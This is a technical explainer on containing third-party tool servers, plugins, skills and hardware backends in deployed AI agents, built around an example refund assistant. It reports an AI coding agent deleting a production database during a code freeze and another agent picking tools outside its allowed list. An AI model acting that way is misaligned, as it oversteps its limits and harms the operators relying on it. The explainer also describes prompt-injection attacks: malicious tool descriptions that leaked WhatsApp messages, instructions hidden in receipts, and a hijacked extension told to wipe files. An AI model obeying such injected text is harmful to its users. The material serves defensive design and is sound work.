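# Containing third-party plugins, tools and hardware backends in deployed AI systems

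## Third-party components and what it means to contain them

A deployed AI system consists of a model and the software around it, and the operator usually writes only some of that software. A payments company may supply the functions that issue refunds, an open-source project may supply the code that reads PDF files, and a chip maker may supply the software that runs the model on its accelerator. Fault containment means keeping an error or an attack in one of these parts from damaging the rest of the system.

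The application at the centre is the *host*. It runs the model, holds the user's session and selects which outside components to call. A language model only outputs text, and another program must act on that text before anything changes in a database or a bank account. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps) as a model coupled with an "execution harness", which assembles the model's input, carries out its actions, stores state and checks results. The host is that harness, and most of the limits an operator can set are in it.

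### Four kinds of component

A *third-party component* is any part of the system that someone other than the operator wrote or runs. The common kinds differ in how close they are to the host.

A *tool server* is a program that offers functions to a model through a protocol, most often the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. GitHub's tool server, for example, lets a model read and write a user's code repositories. The host exchanges messages with the tool server, which may run on the operator's machine or the vendor's.

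An *in-process plugin* is a library that the host loads into its own running program, such as a converter that turns PDF files into plain text. The host calls the plugin directly, without passing messages, and the plugin shares the host's memory and permissions.

A *skill* is a package of written instructions for a task, such as a retailer's steps for handling a return. Anthropic describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that Claude loads when they are relevant. *Introducing Claude Skills* notes that they can include executable code.

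A *hardware backend* carries out the model's computations on a particular kind of chip behind a common interface. This lets the inference engine (the program that runs a trained model and serves its answers) use different makers' chips without being rewritten. The open-source engine vLLM has a platform interface for this purpose.

Different kinds of third-party components have begun to merge. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic announced a beta feature that lets a tool server publish skills, which are written instructions for the model, alongside its functions. Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian already offer them, according to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*. The skills update with the server, and the user installs nothing, as ITmedia reported in *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026). Diario TI also observed that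 the announcement gives no detail on how anyone reviews the instructions. An operator who approved a vendor for its functions may now also have that vendor's instructions in the model's context.

### From ChatGPT plugins to the July 2026 specification

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023 (*OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT*, SiliconANGLE, 23 March 2023). According to OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, a developer published a manifest file with one description of the plugin for people and another for the model, and ChatGPT placed the documentation of each enabled plugin in the model's prompt. Testers found that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI limited its own two plugins in different ways to address different dangers. The web browser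 could make only GET requests, which fetch a page but submit no form, and the Python interpreter ran behind a firewall with no internet access. OpenAI has since deprecated plugins, but the practice of putting third-party text into the prompt has continued.

OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected open standards to emerge. The one that took hold was MCP, from its competitor Anthropic. David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released the protocol on 25 November, as Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) recount in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft integrated it within a few months, according to Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary* (2025). In December 2025 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic published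 its skills format as an open standard the same month, according to its *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* (2025).

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026 rebuilt the protocol's core so that every request stands alone and carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Earlier versions began with a handshake and could keep a session open. The tool's name now also travels in an HTTP header, so a gateway between host and server can authorise or refuse a call without parsing its body. This helps an operator who has a gateway and has written rules for it. SecurityWeek judged that the overhaul shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators (*New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, 2026).

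They already carried much of that burden. In May, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. It quoted MCP's own documentation, which states that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles.

Usage figures come mostly from parties with a stake in the protocol. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, so tool calls are a better measure. Claude handled more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, in *MCP Usage Surged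 as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), puts MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level, but does not give the January level.

### The running example: a shop's assistant

An online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and grants refunds. The shop wrote the host. An outside vendor runs the tool server that looks up orders and pays refunds. When a customer uploads a receipt, a document-conversion plugin inside the host's process turns the file into text. The model runs on an inference engine that sends its computations through a chip vendor's accelerator backend.

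If nothing limited them, the worst each could do is roughly this:

| Component | Worst outcome without limits |
|---|---|
| Order-and-refund tool server | Pays refunds on any order to any account, keeps every customer record that the host sends, and returns text that steers the assistant into misusing its other tools |
| Document-conversion plugin | Reads the host's memory and files, including its passwords and access tokens, and then does anything the host could do |
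| Accelerator backend | Corrupts the model's output in every conversation without raising an error; hostile code in it could also copy every prompt |

Of the three components, the plugin may have the broadest access. Its job is only to convert a file, but because it runs inside the host process, it can access everything the host holds, including the credentials for the refund server.

### Code, text and returned values

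A component can affect the system by executing code, putting text into the model's context, or returning a value that a later step depends on. A limit that works for one of these does little to contain the others.

Code that runs on the operator's machine can do whatever its permissions allow, even if the model never reads its output. The NSA describes open-source MCP agents that passed unchecked parameters to simple tools, which let attackers run arbitrary commands. It also cites CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in a program for testing tool servers that could let a crafted message start code remotely. The suitable limit is a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts the files, network addresses and system calls a program can reach. The shop's converter needs one input file, one output and no network. A sandbox can hold it to that whatever its code attempts, but doesn't control what the converted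 text says.

Third-party text takes effect through the model. Tool descriptions, results and skills enter the same context as the operator's instructions, and the model may treat any of them as a command. In *indirect prompt injection*, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious tool server to a system that already had a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the MCP client, the part of the host that talks to servers, to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval.

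This happened despite a design principle in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The malicious server did not need to see into the WhatsApp server, because the host had given one model access to both and the model connected them. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped the WhatsApp connection from reading the messages. The limits that apply to text are those on what the host allows after the model has read it: which tools stay available, whether data from one server may go to another, and which actions require a person's consent.

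Skills are harder to monitor than tool calls. Help Net Security, in *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, reported on a white paper from the security company Noma, which examined hundreds of popular tool servers and skills. A defender can log the parameters and response of a tool call, but can only see a skill load, later notice that an email was sent or a file deleted, and guess which instruction caused it. Noma says skills have one advantage, which is that they are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand. A skill that arrives through a tool server and changes when the server does loses that advantage.

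A returned value can do harm even if it contains no hostile code or instructions. If the order lookup returns £400 for an order that cost £40, the value is a correctly formatted number, and the assistant refunds £400. A fault in the accelerator backend can be equally hard to notice, since the engine receives numbers of the expected type and shape and turns them into fluent text. These are *silent faults*, wrong results that raise no error and satisfy the interface's rules. Neither a sandbox nor a search for suspicious wording will catch them. The shop has to compare the result with something that does not depend on the same component, such as its own payment records for the order price or a second implementation for the backend. The NSA's list of risks in MCP systems includes one agent assuming that another's output is valid without verifying it.

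### Authority, accident and attack

How much damage any of this can do depends on the permissions of the component, or of the host acting on its behalf. *Least privilege* is the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its task requires. The GitHub tool server illustrates the risk of not applying it. According to the NSA, users gave the server blanket access to act for them, so its tools could read and write across both private and public repositories, and malicious or compromised tools could copy private content into public view.

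A *confused deputy* is a program induced to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The shop's assistant can easily become one because it serves all customers and may look up any order, while each customer may see only their own. If text in an uploaded receipt causes the model to fetch a stranger's order, the tool server receives a valid request from an authorized caller. The injection is useful to an attacker because the assistant has more authority than the customer. An operator can try to block injections or reduce the assistant's authority, but reducing its authority (with a credential that opens only the current customer's orders) still works when an injection gets through. Such a leak combines untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally. According to Help Net Security, half of the tool servers in Noma's analysis that could communicate externally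 also had access to the other two in the same toolset.

Damage can come from an accident, such as a bug, a bad update or a model that misreads a request, or from a deliberate attack. Help Net Security describes a case of each, with similar threatened losses. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Somebody hijacked Amazon Q's extension for the VS Code editor by submitting a malicious change on GitHub, with instructions to wipe the local filesystem and the user's cloud resources. The article lists both under patterns that need no attacker, but this is true only of Replit. Although the Replit deletion was the agent's own error rather than a vendor's, an agent without permission to delete production data could not have carried out either deletion.

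The host cannot distinguish a malicious delete command from a mistaken one, because both are well-formed calls from a caller with permission. A limit that relies on recognising malice therefore misses honest mistakes. Trial runs catch frequent mistakes but not a patient attacker. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it only after its second use. One boundary therefore has to cover both attacks and accidents, and it has to specify permitted effects (which records, how much money, which network addresses) whatever the cause. It must be strong enough to stop attackers, and it must also apply to components that nobody has reason to suspect, since accidents happen there too.

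### Finding where a boundary first failed

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, surveyed work available up to June 2026 and sorted it by the interface at which a system first loses isolation. They distinguish five boundaries:

- user-agent: a user's content should remain a request or data and never become privileged control;
- agent-tool: tools should extend what the agent can do without taking over how it decides;
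- agent-execution: something should be able to check, delay or block a decision before it becomes an action;
- agent-agent: one agent's message should remain a bounded contribution, which other agents do not trust by default;
- system-environment: web pages, emails and retrieved documents should remain observations.

Each interface $i$ has a contract $\Gamma_i = (T_i, A_i, C_i, S_i)$, which fixes the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass through it. For the shop's refund server, $T$ might require that results be treated as order data and never as instructions, $A$ might restrict each call to the current customer's orders, $C$ might limit the server to lookups and refunds of up to £100, and $S$ might keep everything it returns out of long-term memory. A transfer violates the contract only when it exceeds one of these four scopes. When a chain of events violates several contracts,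 Jing and colleagues call the first one violated the primary boundary and treat the later violations as propagation.

Suppose a receipt contains hidden instructions that lead an assistant to issue an improper refund. The refund server pays out the money, but the first violation happens earlier, when the file's content gains control over the assistant. That violation is at the user-agent boundary if the customer uploaded the file, and at the system-environment boundary if the assistant fetched it from a supplier's website. Jing and colleagues admit that such assignments take judgement. The rule helps with diagnosis because it directs investigators upstream of the component that did the visible harm, but it is less useful for deciding where to spend effort. A £100 cap at the refund server would have limited this loss wherever the instructions entered, yet the survey finds mature benchmarks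 mainly for the user-agent and system-environment boundaries, with checks on execution studied less systematically.

The scheme also does little to address returned values that are wrong. For example, a £90 refund on a £40 order stays within all four scopes of the shop's contract if it is made for the right customer through the right function. The five boundaries surround the agent's core, and none is specific to the accelerator backend, which computes the core's output.

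## Writing the contract between the host and a tool

An *interface contract* sets out what each side of an interface may send, must return and may assume. Jing and colleagues' contract for a boundary covers everything that crosses it. A host about to pay a refund needs a narrower contract that a program can test on every call.

The usual form for such a contract comes from a logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. In it, $\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}$ means that if the *precondition* $P$ holds before the command $C$ runs, the *postcondition* $Q$ holds when it finishes. A programmer establishes such a claim by studying the code of $C$. The shop cannot do this for the refund server, whose code runs on the vendor's machines, so it can rely on $Q$ only where it checks the outcome itself. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that when a program acts on a language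 model's replies, the guarantee has to come from the code around the call.

A working contract adds types, side effects and limits. For the shop's refund tool the clauses might be these:

| Clause | For the refund tool | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input types | An order number and a whole number of pence | Host and server | Before the call |
| Preconditions | The order belongs to this customer, and enough of the payment remains to refund | Whoever holds the records, here the shop | Just before the call |
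| Output types | A refund number, the order number, the amount and a status | Host | On arrival, before the model reads the result |
| Postconditions | One refund of that amount reaches the original card | Host, from the payment provider's records | After the call, sometimes days later |
| Side effects | No other order changes, and the vendor keeps no extra customer data | Vendor; the host sees only what reaches systems it can read | In trials before adoption and in later audits |
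| Time and size | An answer within 10 seconds and under 4 kilobytes | Host | During the call |

Side effects are the hardest part of the contract for the host to verify. The host can check the payment records for a second refund, but it can't check whether the vendor has copied a customer's address into a marketing list. The practical remedy is to send the vendor less data. A refund call that contains only an order number and an amount tells the vendor little it doesn't already know.

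### An MCP tool definition, field by field

A tool server describes each of its functions in a *tool definition*, a short document in JSON (a text format for structured data) that the host fetches. *Tools*, part of the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026, sets the rules for these definitions. As in internet standards, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for a good reason.

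| Field | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | No rule on its form | Have 1 to 128 letters, digits, underscores, hyphens or dots, and be unique within the server |
| `description` | No rule | No rule |
| `inputSchema` | Be a valid JSON Schema object | Accept only an empty object if the tool takes no parameters |
| `outputSchema` (optional) | If it is present, the server returns structured results that fit it | The client validates results against it |
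| `annotations` (optional) | The client treats them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | No rule |

A definition can also contain a title and icons for display. JSON Schema is a standard language for specifying which fields a piece of data may have, along with their types and limits. The specification allows a vendor to omit the output schema and a host to skip checking results against it. If the refund server publishes no output schema, the shop can write one and check the server's results against it.

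Annotations describe a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. If the shop's host skipped its confirmation prompt for every tool annotated as read-only, a vendor could switch off the prompt for a tool that pays out money by adding one line to the tool's definition, so the shop has to decide for itself which tools are dangerous.

The Model Context Protocol does not verify the name a server gives itself. Its *Overview* describes the server name and version in each result as self-reported and intended for display, logging and debugging, and recommends against relying on them for security decisions. Two servers can use the same name, and both can offer a tool called `search`. A host can keep the two tools apart by prefixing each tool's name with an identifier that the operator assigned when setting up the connection.

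Schemas come from the vendor, so they need some caution. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, since July they may use every keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, and a structured result may be any JSON value. A vendor can now write conditional rules, such as requiring a reason code for refunds above £20. A hostile vendor can also write a schema so complex that it ties up the host's validator, so the protocol recommends bounds such as a maximum depth or a time limit for each validation. It also forbids implementations from automatically fetching any part of a schema stored at a network address. Otherwise, a vendor's schema could direct the validator to addresses inside the operator's network.

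The Model Context Protocol places most of its mandatory security requirements (MUSTs) on the server, which has to validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise its outputs. It only recommends (SHOULD) that the client ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, validate results before the model receives them, set timeouts and keep a log. The stricter duties thus fall on the party the host is least able to inspect. An operator who wants the client's measures guaranteed has to make those SHOULDs mandatory in its own host.

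### A loose schema and a tight one

The vendor of the refund server might publish this input schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_number": { "type": "string" },
    "amount_pence": { "type": "number" },
    "pay_to": { "type": "string" }
  }
}
```

The schema excludes very little, though it looks reasonable. In JSON Schema, a field is optional unless the schema lists it as required, and extra fields are allowed unless the schema forbids them, so an empty object passes. A negative amount also passes. The optional `pay_to` field lets the model name any account. According to the vendor's manual, if the field is omitted, the money returns to the card that paid.

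A tight schema for the same tool closes these gaps:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_number": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{8}$"
    },
    "amount_pence": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 1,
      "maximum": 5000
    }
  },
  "required": ["order_number", "amount_pence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Without the `^` and `$`, the pattern would match any text that contains an order number, including a paragraph of instructions with one in the middle. The amount is in whole pence, which avoids rounding and any doubt about whether 40 means pounds or pence. The maximum is £50, lower than the £100 cap imagined earlier, and the shop sends larger refunds to a member of staff. The last line rejects any field that the schema does not list, so the model can no longer choose an account.

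The shop can enforce the second schema without waiting for the vendor to adopt it. Its host can show the model this tighter schema instead of the vendor's and forward only the calls that fit it. The server will still accept those calls, because any call that fits the tighter schema also fits the vendor's.

| Call | Loose schema | Tight schema |
|---|---|---|
| No fields at all | Passes | Fails |
| £20 refund with a new account in `pay_to` | Passes | Fails |
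| Refund of minus £40 | Passes | Fails |
| Refund of £4,000 | Passes | Fails |
| £20 refund on the customer's own £40 order | Passes | Passes |
| £20 refund on a stranger's order | Passes | Passes |
| Third £20 refund on the same £40 order | Passes | Passes |

### Preconditions from the shop's own records

The last two calls in the table are wrong, and no schema could refuse them. A schema sees the text of one call. Whether an order belongs to the person in the conversation, and how much of its price the shop has already returned, are facts in a database. The shop has to write them as preconditions. If $u$ is the logged-in customer, $o$ the order and $a$ the amount in pence, then

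$$P(u,o,a):\quad \mathrm{owner}(o)=u \;\;\wedge\;\; a \le \mathrm{paid}(o)-\mathrm{refunded}(o).$$

If an order cost £40 and £15 has already been refunded, the second condition allows a further refund of at most £25. A request for £30 passes the tight schema but fails this condition.

The value of $u$ must come from the login session, which the host holds. If the model supplied it as an argument, text in an uploaded receipt could cause it to supply another user's. The price and earlier refunds must come from the shop's own records, not from the vendor's lookup tool. The shop must also do the ownership check itself, because the vendor's server receives only the shop's credential. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server should treat an identifier it hands out, such as a shopping-basket number, only as a name, and check the caller's authorisation each time it appears. The same applies to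 an order number, since knowing it doesn't entitle anyone to the refund.

A correct precondition can still allow excess refunds when requests arrive together. Suppose two requests for £20 arrive when £25 remains. If the host checks both before it records either, both pass and the shop pays £40. The host should therefore check the balance and reserve the amount in a single database transaction, and only then call the server. A reservation counts towards $\mathrm{refunded}(o)$ until the host learns whether the payment went through.

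*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a formal account of what the host has built. Let $D_T(i,s,s')$ mean that tool $T$, given input $i$, can take the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. Adding a precondition produces a new tool with the same inputs and the same code but fewer permitted transitions:

$$D_{T|P}(i,s,s') := P(i,s)\wedge D_T(i,s,s').$$

The condition $P$ refers only to $i$ and $s$. It determines whether the tool may start but doesn't limit what a faulty tool does after that. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a settlement tool that takes no arguments from its caller and can run only when the goal condition holds. The shop could use a similar design for full refunds, with a tool that accepts an order number and lets the host fill in the amount.

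The host should also *fail closed*, which means refusing the operation when it cannot evaluate $P$, perhaps because the order database is down. In the worked example of *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), an agent approves product reviews, and a review stays pending if the policy service is unavailable. Weng and colleagues found the opposite behavior in an optional safety feature of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The feature uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy, and it allows the call if the model's reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request fails. Five of the feature's six return paths allow the call.

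Refusing a tool call does not have to end the customer's conversation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each proposed call before the tool runs. The monitor blocks violating calls by default, but a contract can instead specify that it redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate to a person. A refund above the remaining balance is a good case to escalate, since the customer may have a claim that is missing from the records.

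### Checking the result and the payment

The host can check the form of the server's reply as soon as it arrives. A tight output schema for the refund tool would require a refund number in a fixed pattern, the order number, the amount, and a status of paid, pending or refused. It would have no free-text field. This also leaves very little room for injected instructions, because a sentence would not match the refund number's pattern or any of the three statuses.

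The Model Context Protocol recommends that a tool that returns structured data also return the same data as plain text, for older clients. Nothing guarantees that the two copies match, so a host that validates the structured copy but gives the model the text copy is passing on text it hasn't checked. The host should discard the text and pass on only the structured data it validated.

The host can next compare the reply with the request and reject a result that names a different order or amount. A matching reply is still only the vendor's claim that money moved. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a false success message in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated health-record system. The benchmark's tool reports that each write to a patient's record succeeded, although it performs no write. The benchmark's designers chose this simplification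 and documented it in their paper, but the agent is not told, and the grader accepts the message as evidence. The shop needs evidence from the payment provider, whose statement shows whether one refund of the right amount left the account.

A postcondition is checked after the call has run, when a payment, for example, has already been made. It can keep a bad result out of the model's context and raise an alarm, but *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* points out that suppressing a result does not undo the effects of the call that produced it. Checks on the result can therefore provide most of the protection for a tool that only reads data, but a tool that makes payments, sends messages or deletes data needs preconditions, which are checked before the call.

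Limits on time and size apply while the call is running. The Model Context Protocol recommends timeouts without suggesting a figure, so the operator has to choose one for each tool. The host also needs a separate limit on reply size, because it would have to receive and parse a huge reply before a maximum length in the output schema could reject it. The host should count bytes as they arrive and stop reading at the limit. A timeout leaves it unclear whether the server paid the refund before the connection dropped, so the reservation in the shop's records should stay in place until somebody finds out.

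### Why the description is the weakest clause

The model uses a tool's description field to learn what the tool is for and when to use it. Suppose the vendor's description includes the sentence "Never refund more than the customer paid." The model will usually follow this guidance, but it may miscalculate or follow a contrary instruction in a receipt instead. A validator can't enforce the rule in this form, because it needs a numeric maximum to check the refund against.

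Weng and colleagues rank constraints by how firmly a program enforces them. A *prompt-only* constraint is a request to the model that no code verifies. With a *code-checked* constraint, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs it if it fails. A *capability-bound* constraint cannot be broken because the means of breaking it are absent. The shop can move its rules up this scale. The rule "refunds go to the original card" is prompt-only if it is just a sentence in the description. It becomes code-checked if the host compares the requested account with the card on file, and capability-bound for the model if the shop removes the `pay_to` field.

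Developers leave many rules only in the prompt when code could easily enforce them. Across 40 open-source agents, Weng and colleagues found that no code verified 67% of the constraints in prompts, including 268 that concerned only the form of a reply and that code could have checked. TradingAgents, a financial agent, asks the model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

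A tool's description can also be false. The audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the code of 34 state-changing tools in four agent benchmarks matched the tools' descriptions. In tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the description of a tool that adds mobile data includes the condition "Line status must be Active", but the code that checks this is commented out. When the auditors called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes, billed the customer $80 and reported success. In AgentDojo, another of the benchmarks, at least 5 of the 25 state-changing tools differed from their descriptions.

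These tools are simulated, so the rate for AgentDojo does not carry over to commercial servers. The method still applies to those servers because it makes a tool's description testable. A person rewrites each promise in the description as a condition that a program can evaluate, then calls the tool with inputs that should fail. Passing such a test proves little. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects, their checker missed most of them, usually because a clause covered the defect but no trial call triggered it.

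The shop can avoid some of this by writing its own tool descriptions. The host controls what enters the model's context, so it can replace the vendor's text with two sentences that state the tool's purpose and the unit of the amount. The vendor then can't hide instructions in the description, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, or change them after approval. The model may still ignore the description, so every rule that matters needs a check in code.

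### How contract checks perform in tests

Checking schemas alone would miss most of the bad calls that coding agents make. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of one coding agent and confirmed 9,595 tool calls that rested on a false assumption about the environment. Only 12.7% of these calls broke the tool's schema. More than 85% involved false assumptions about files or Python modules, such as a path that did not exist. The sample came from calls that had failed with an error, so it does not measure calls that run without an error but do the wrong thing, such as refunding the wrong customer's order.

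The StateMirror program extracts the assumptions behind a call and checks them against the actual files before the call runs. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and the median check took 1.5 milliseconds without using a model. The reported scores imply that it caught roughly 72% of the bad calls. If it cannot decide, it lets the call through. That suits a coding agent, which typically recovers from a bad call after losing three steps, but the refund tool needs undecided calls to be blocked.

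Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, put checks on both sides of the call. ToolGate keeps a store of verified facts, permits only tools whose preconditions those facts satisfy, and adds a result to the store only if it passes the tool's postcondition. Liu and colleagues tested it on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses working MCP servers. With the model GPT-5.2, the average success rate was:

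| Version of ToolGate | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |

The checks stopped 17.6% of calls before execution, most often because the model had invented a value, and rejected another 11.8% after it, most often because the tool had returned nothing.

ToolGate's gain over other methods is smaller than its gain over a version without its checks. The best competing method averaged 51.5%, and in two of the three groups, with 33 and 40 tasks, the difference is two tasks each. The postconditions in the worked examples are also shallow. One rejects a weather report that lacks a humidity field but would accept any number as the temperature. The larger obstacle for a shop is that after a rejection, ToolGate marks the tool as failed and tries the next suitable one. This is harmless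 for weather, but if a refund server had paid and then returned a malformed receipt, a second tool could pay again.

Writing these contracts by hand is a burden for a host with hundreds of tools. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to infer them. Each contract lists what must be known before a call, what the call produces, how risky it is and optionally what it costs. A filter then shows the agent only the tool it needs next. In 102 tasks drawn from a registry of 100 synthetic tools, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with inferred contracts, 99.0% with reference contracts and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools at once. The best results required records of earlier runs as well as documentation. When contracts were inferred from documentation alone, the filter offered the correct next tool at only 84.1% of steps. Several models, for instance, concluded that a calendar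 search produces a list of events, when the next tool needed the identifier of one event.

These figures come from mocked tools that never charge anybody, time out or fail to authenticate. The contracts are also too simple for the refund. Their preconditions check only that information is available, so "an order number is known" holds even if the order belongs to a stranger. The records came mainly from successful runs, which show what a tool produces but rarely what it should have refused. Averaged across models, the risk labels matched the reference only about two-thirds of the time, even with full documentation. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts for high-risk actions, and the shop would do better to write the refund contract by hand.

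Existing agents have many checks, but these rarely cover everything the program needs. Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where the 40 agents call a model and use its reply. They derived the contract each place should have from a description of its purpose, without seeing the code, and then compared it with what the code enforces. The code checked both the call and the reply at 82% of these places, but only 5.3% met their whole contract. Programs tended to check whether a reply parsed but not whether the proposed action was one of those available. An agent called JARVIS picked a tool outside its list of candidates in all five trial runs, with no attacker involved. The study covers calls to models, not to tool servers, and other analysts might have drawn up somewhat different contracts.

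Most of the repairs were small. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of the weaknesses in running software and wrote the smallest patch that enforced each missing constraint. All 38 patches stopped the original failure, and 23 closed the weakness completely. Some of the remaining 15 weaknesses required a judgement about meaning that can't be reduced to a fixed pattern, and others needed a real sandbox or infrastructure that a patch cannot add.

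## Deciding which functions are mandatory and which are optional

A contract governs a function that a component already has. The host's designer must also decide which functions a component needs before the host will use it. Every component must implement all *mandatory functions*. A component may leave out *optional functions*, so the host must check for each one and decide what to do if it is missing.

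Each mandatory function excludes some suppliers. If the shop requires partial refunds, it can't use any vendor whose server can only return a whole payment. If it makes them optional, it can use those vendors, but someone has to write, test and maintain another way for the host to help a customer who bought two shirts and returned one.

### Counting the configurations

With $n$ optional functions that vary independently, a component has $2^n$ possible configurations. Ten functions give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If one test run takes ten minutes, testing every configuration takes about a week.

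*Pairwise testing* covers every combination of settings for any two functions, instead of every combination for all ten. For functions A and B, for example, there must be a test with both on, one with both off, one with only A on and one with only B on. Six tests achieve this for every pair among ten functions, A to J:

| Test | Functions switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
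| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Six tests, which take an hour in total, cover all four on/off combinations of any two functions. Every function is off in test 1. Each function is on in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two functions are on in the same three. Any two groups of three drawn from five tests overlap, so any two functions are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each function is also on at least once while the other is off.

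Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three functions have particular settings. For instance, none of the six tests has A, B and J on together. Any three functions have eight combinations of settings, so six tests miss at least two of them. Each test also keeps its settings fixed, so it won't reveal a fault that appears when a component switches settings during a run.

An operator can avoid most of this work by testing only the configurations it will run. The shop, for example, can choose one set of options for its inference engine and leave the rest off, but the engine's developers have to support every operator's choices.

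### What a vLLM backend must supply

The inference engine vLLM once kept the code for every chip in its own codebase. As the number of chips grew, its developers found that hardware-specific code had spread through the project and was hard to maintain, especially when the people who knew a particular chip were unavailable. Since May 2025, a chip vendor has been able to ship its backend as a separate package.

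vLLM's *Plugin System* lists the parts that such a package should contain:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Platform class | Identifies the device and tells vLLM where to find the other parts |
| Configuration check | Runs early in start-up, corrects or rejects settings, and names the worker |
| Worker | Sets up the device, loads the model, measures free memory, allocates the cache and runs each step |
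| Attention backend | Computes attention, the operation that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to others in the text |
| Communicator | Moves data between devices |

The worker may also implement functions for five optional features: speculative decoding, in which a method that uses less compute drafts tokens for the main model to check; LoRA, which adapts a model with small sets of extra weights; sleep mode; graph mode; and data parallelism. Because each feature can be included or left out independently, even a single chip can have 32 configurations.

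vLLM promises to keep its documented plugin interfaces available, but makes vendors responsible for compatibility with the version they target. It has removed several deprecated items from the platform interface since version 0.13, including an argument of the function that validates requests. A backend that met the requirements last year may therefore need changes today.

### Defaults that conceal a missing function

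Much of what the documentation tells vendors to implement already has a default in the code. Jifeng Wu counts about 50 methods and properties that a platform can override, in *vLLM Platform System* (2026), and more than 300 files in vLLM that consult the platform. The base class, from which every vendor's platform class inherits, supplies a default for most of them. The source code that vLLM publishes for version 0.20.1 shows how differently these defaults behave:

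| What vLLM asks the platform | Default | If the vendor forgets to override it |
|---|---|---|
| How much memory does the device have? | Raises an error | vLLM stops when it first asks |
| Does the device support FP8, a compact number format? | No | vLLM treats the format as unavailable |
| Is this model architecture supported? | Accepts every architecture | An unsupported model passes the check |
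| Is this quantization format supported? | Accepts every format while the vendor's list is empty | An unsupported format passes the check |
| Can the device serve this request? | Accepts every request | The device receives requests it cannot handle |

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. vLLM's default list of supported quantization formats is empty, which could mean that the device supports none or that the vendor has not filled in the list. vLLM treats an empty list as no restriction. A safer interface would distinguish "none" from "not stated" and refuse to start if the vendor has not stated which formats the device supports.

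Misspelling a function's name has the same effect as omitting the function. If a vendor names its request check `validate_requests` instead of `validate_request`, Python accepts the extra function and vLLM keeps calling the default, which approves every request. When vLLM looks up an attribute that neither the platform nor PyTorch's module for the device has, it logs a warning and returns `None`, which Python treats as false in a condition. This is cautious when the attribute records whether the device supports a feature, but dangerous when it records whether the device requires one.

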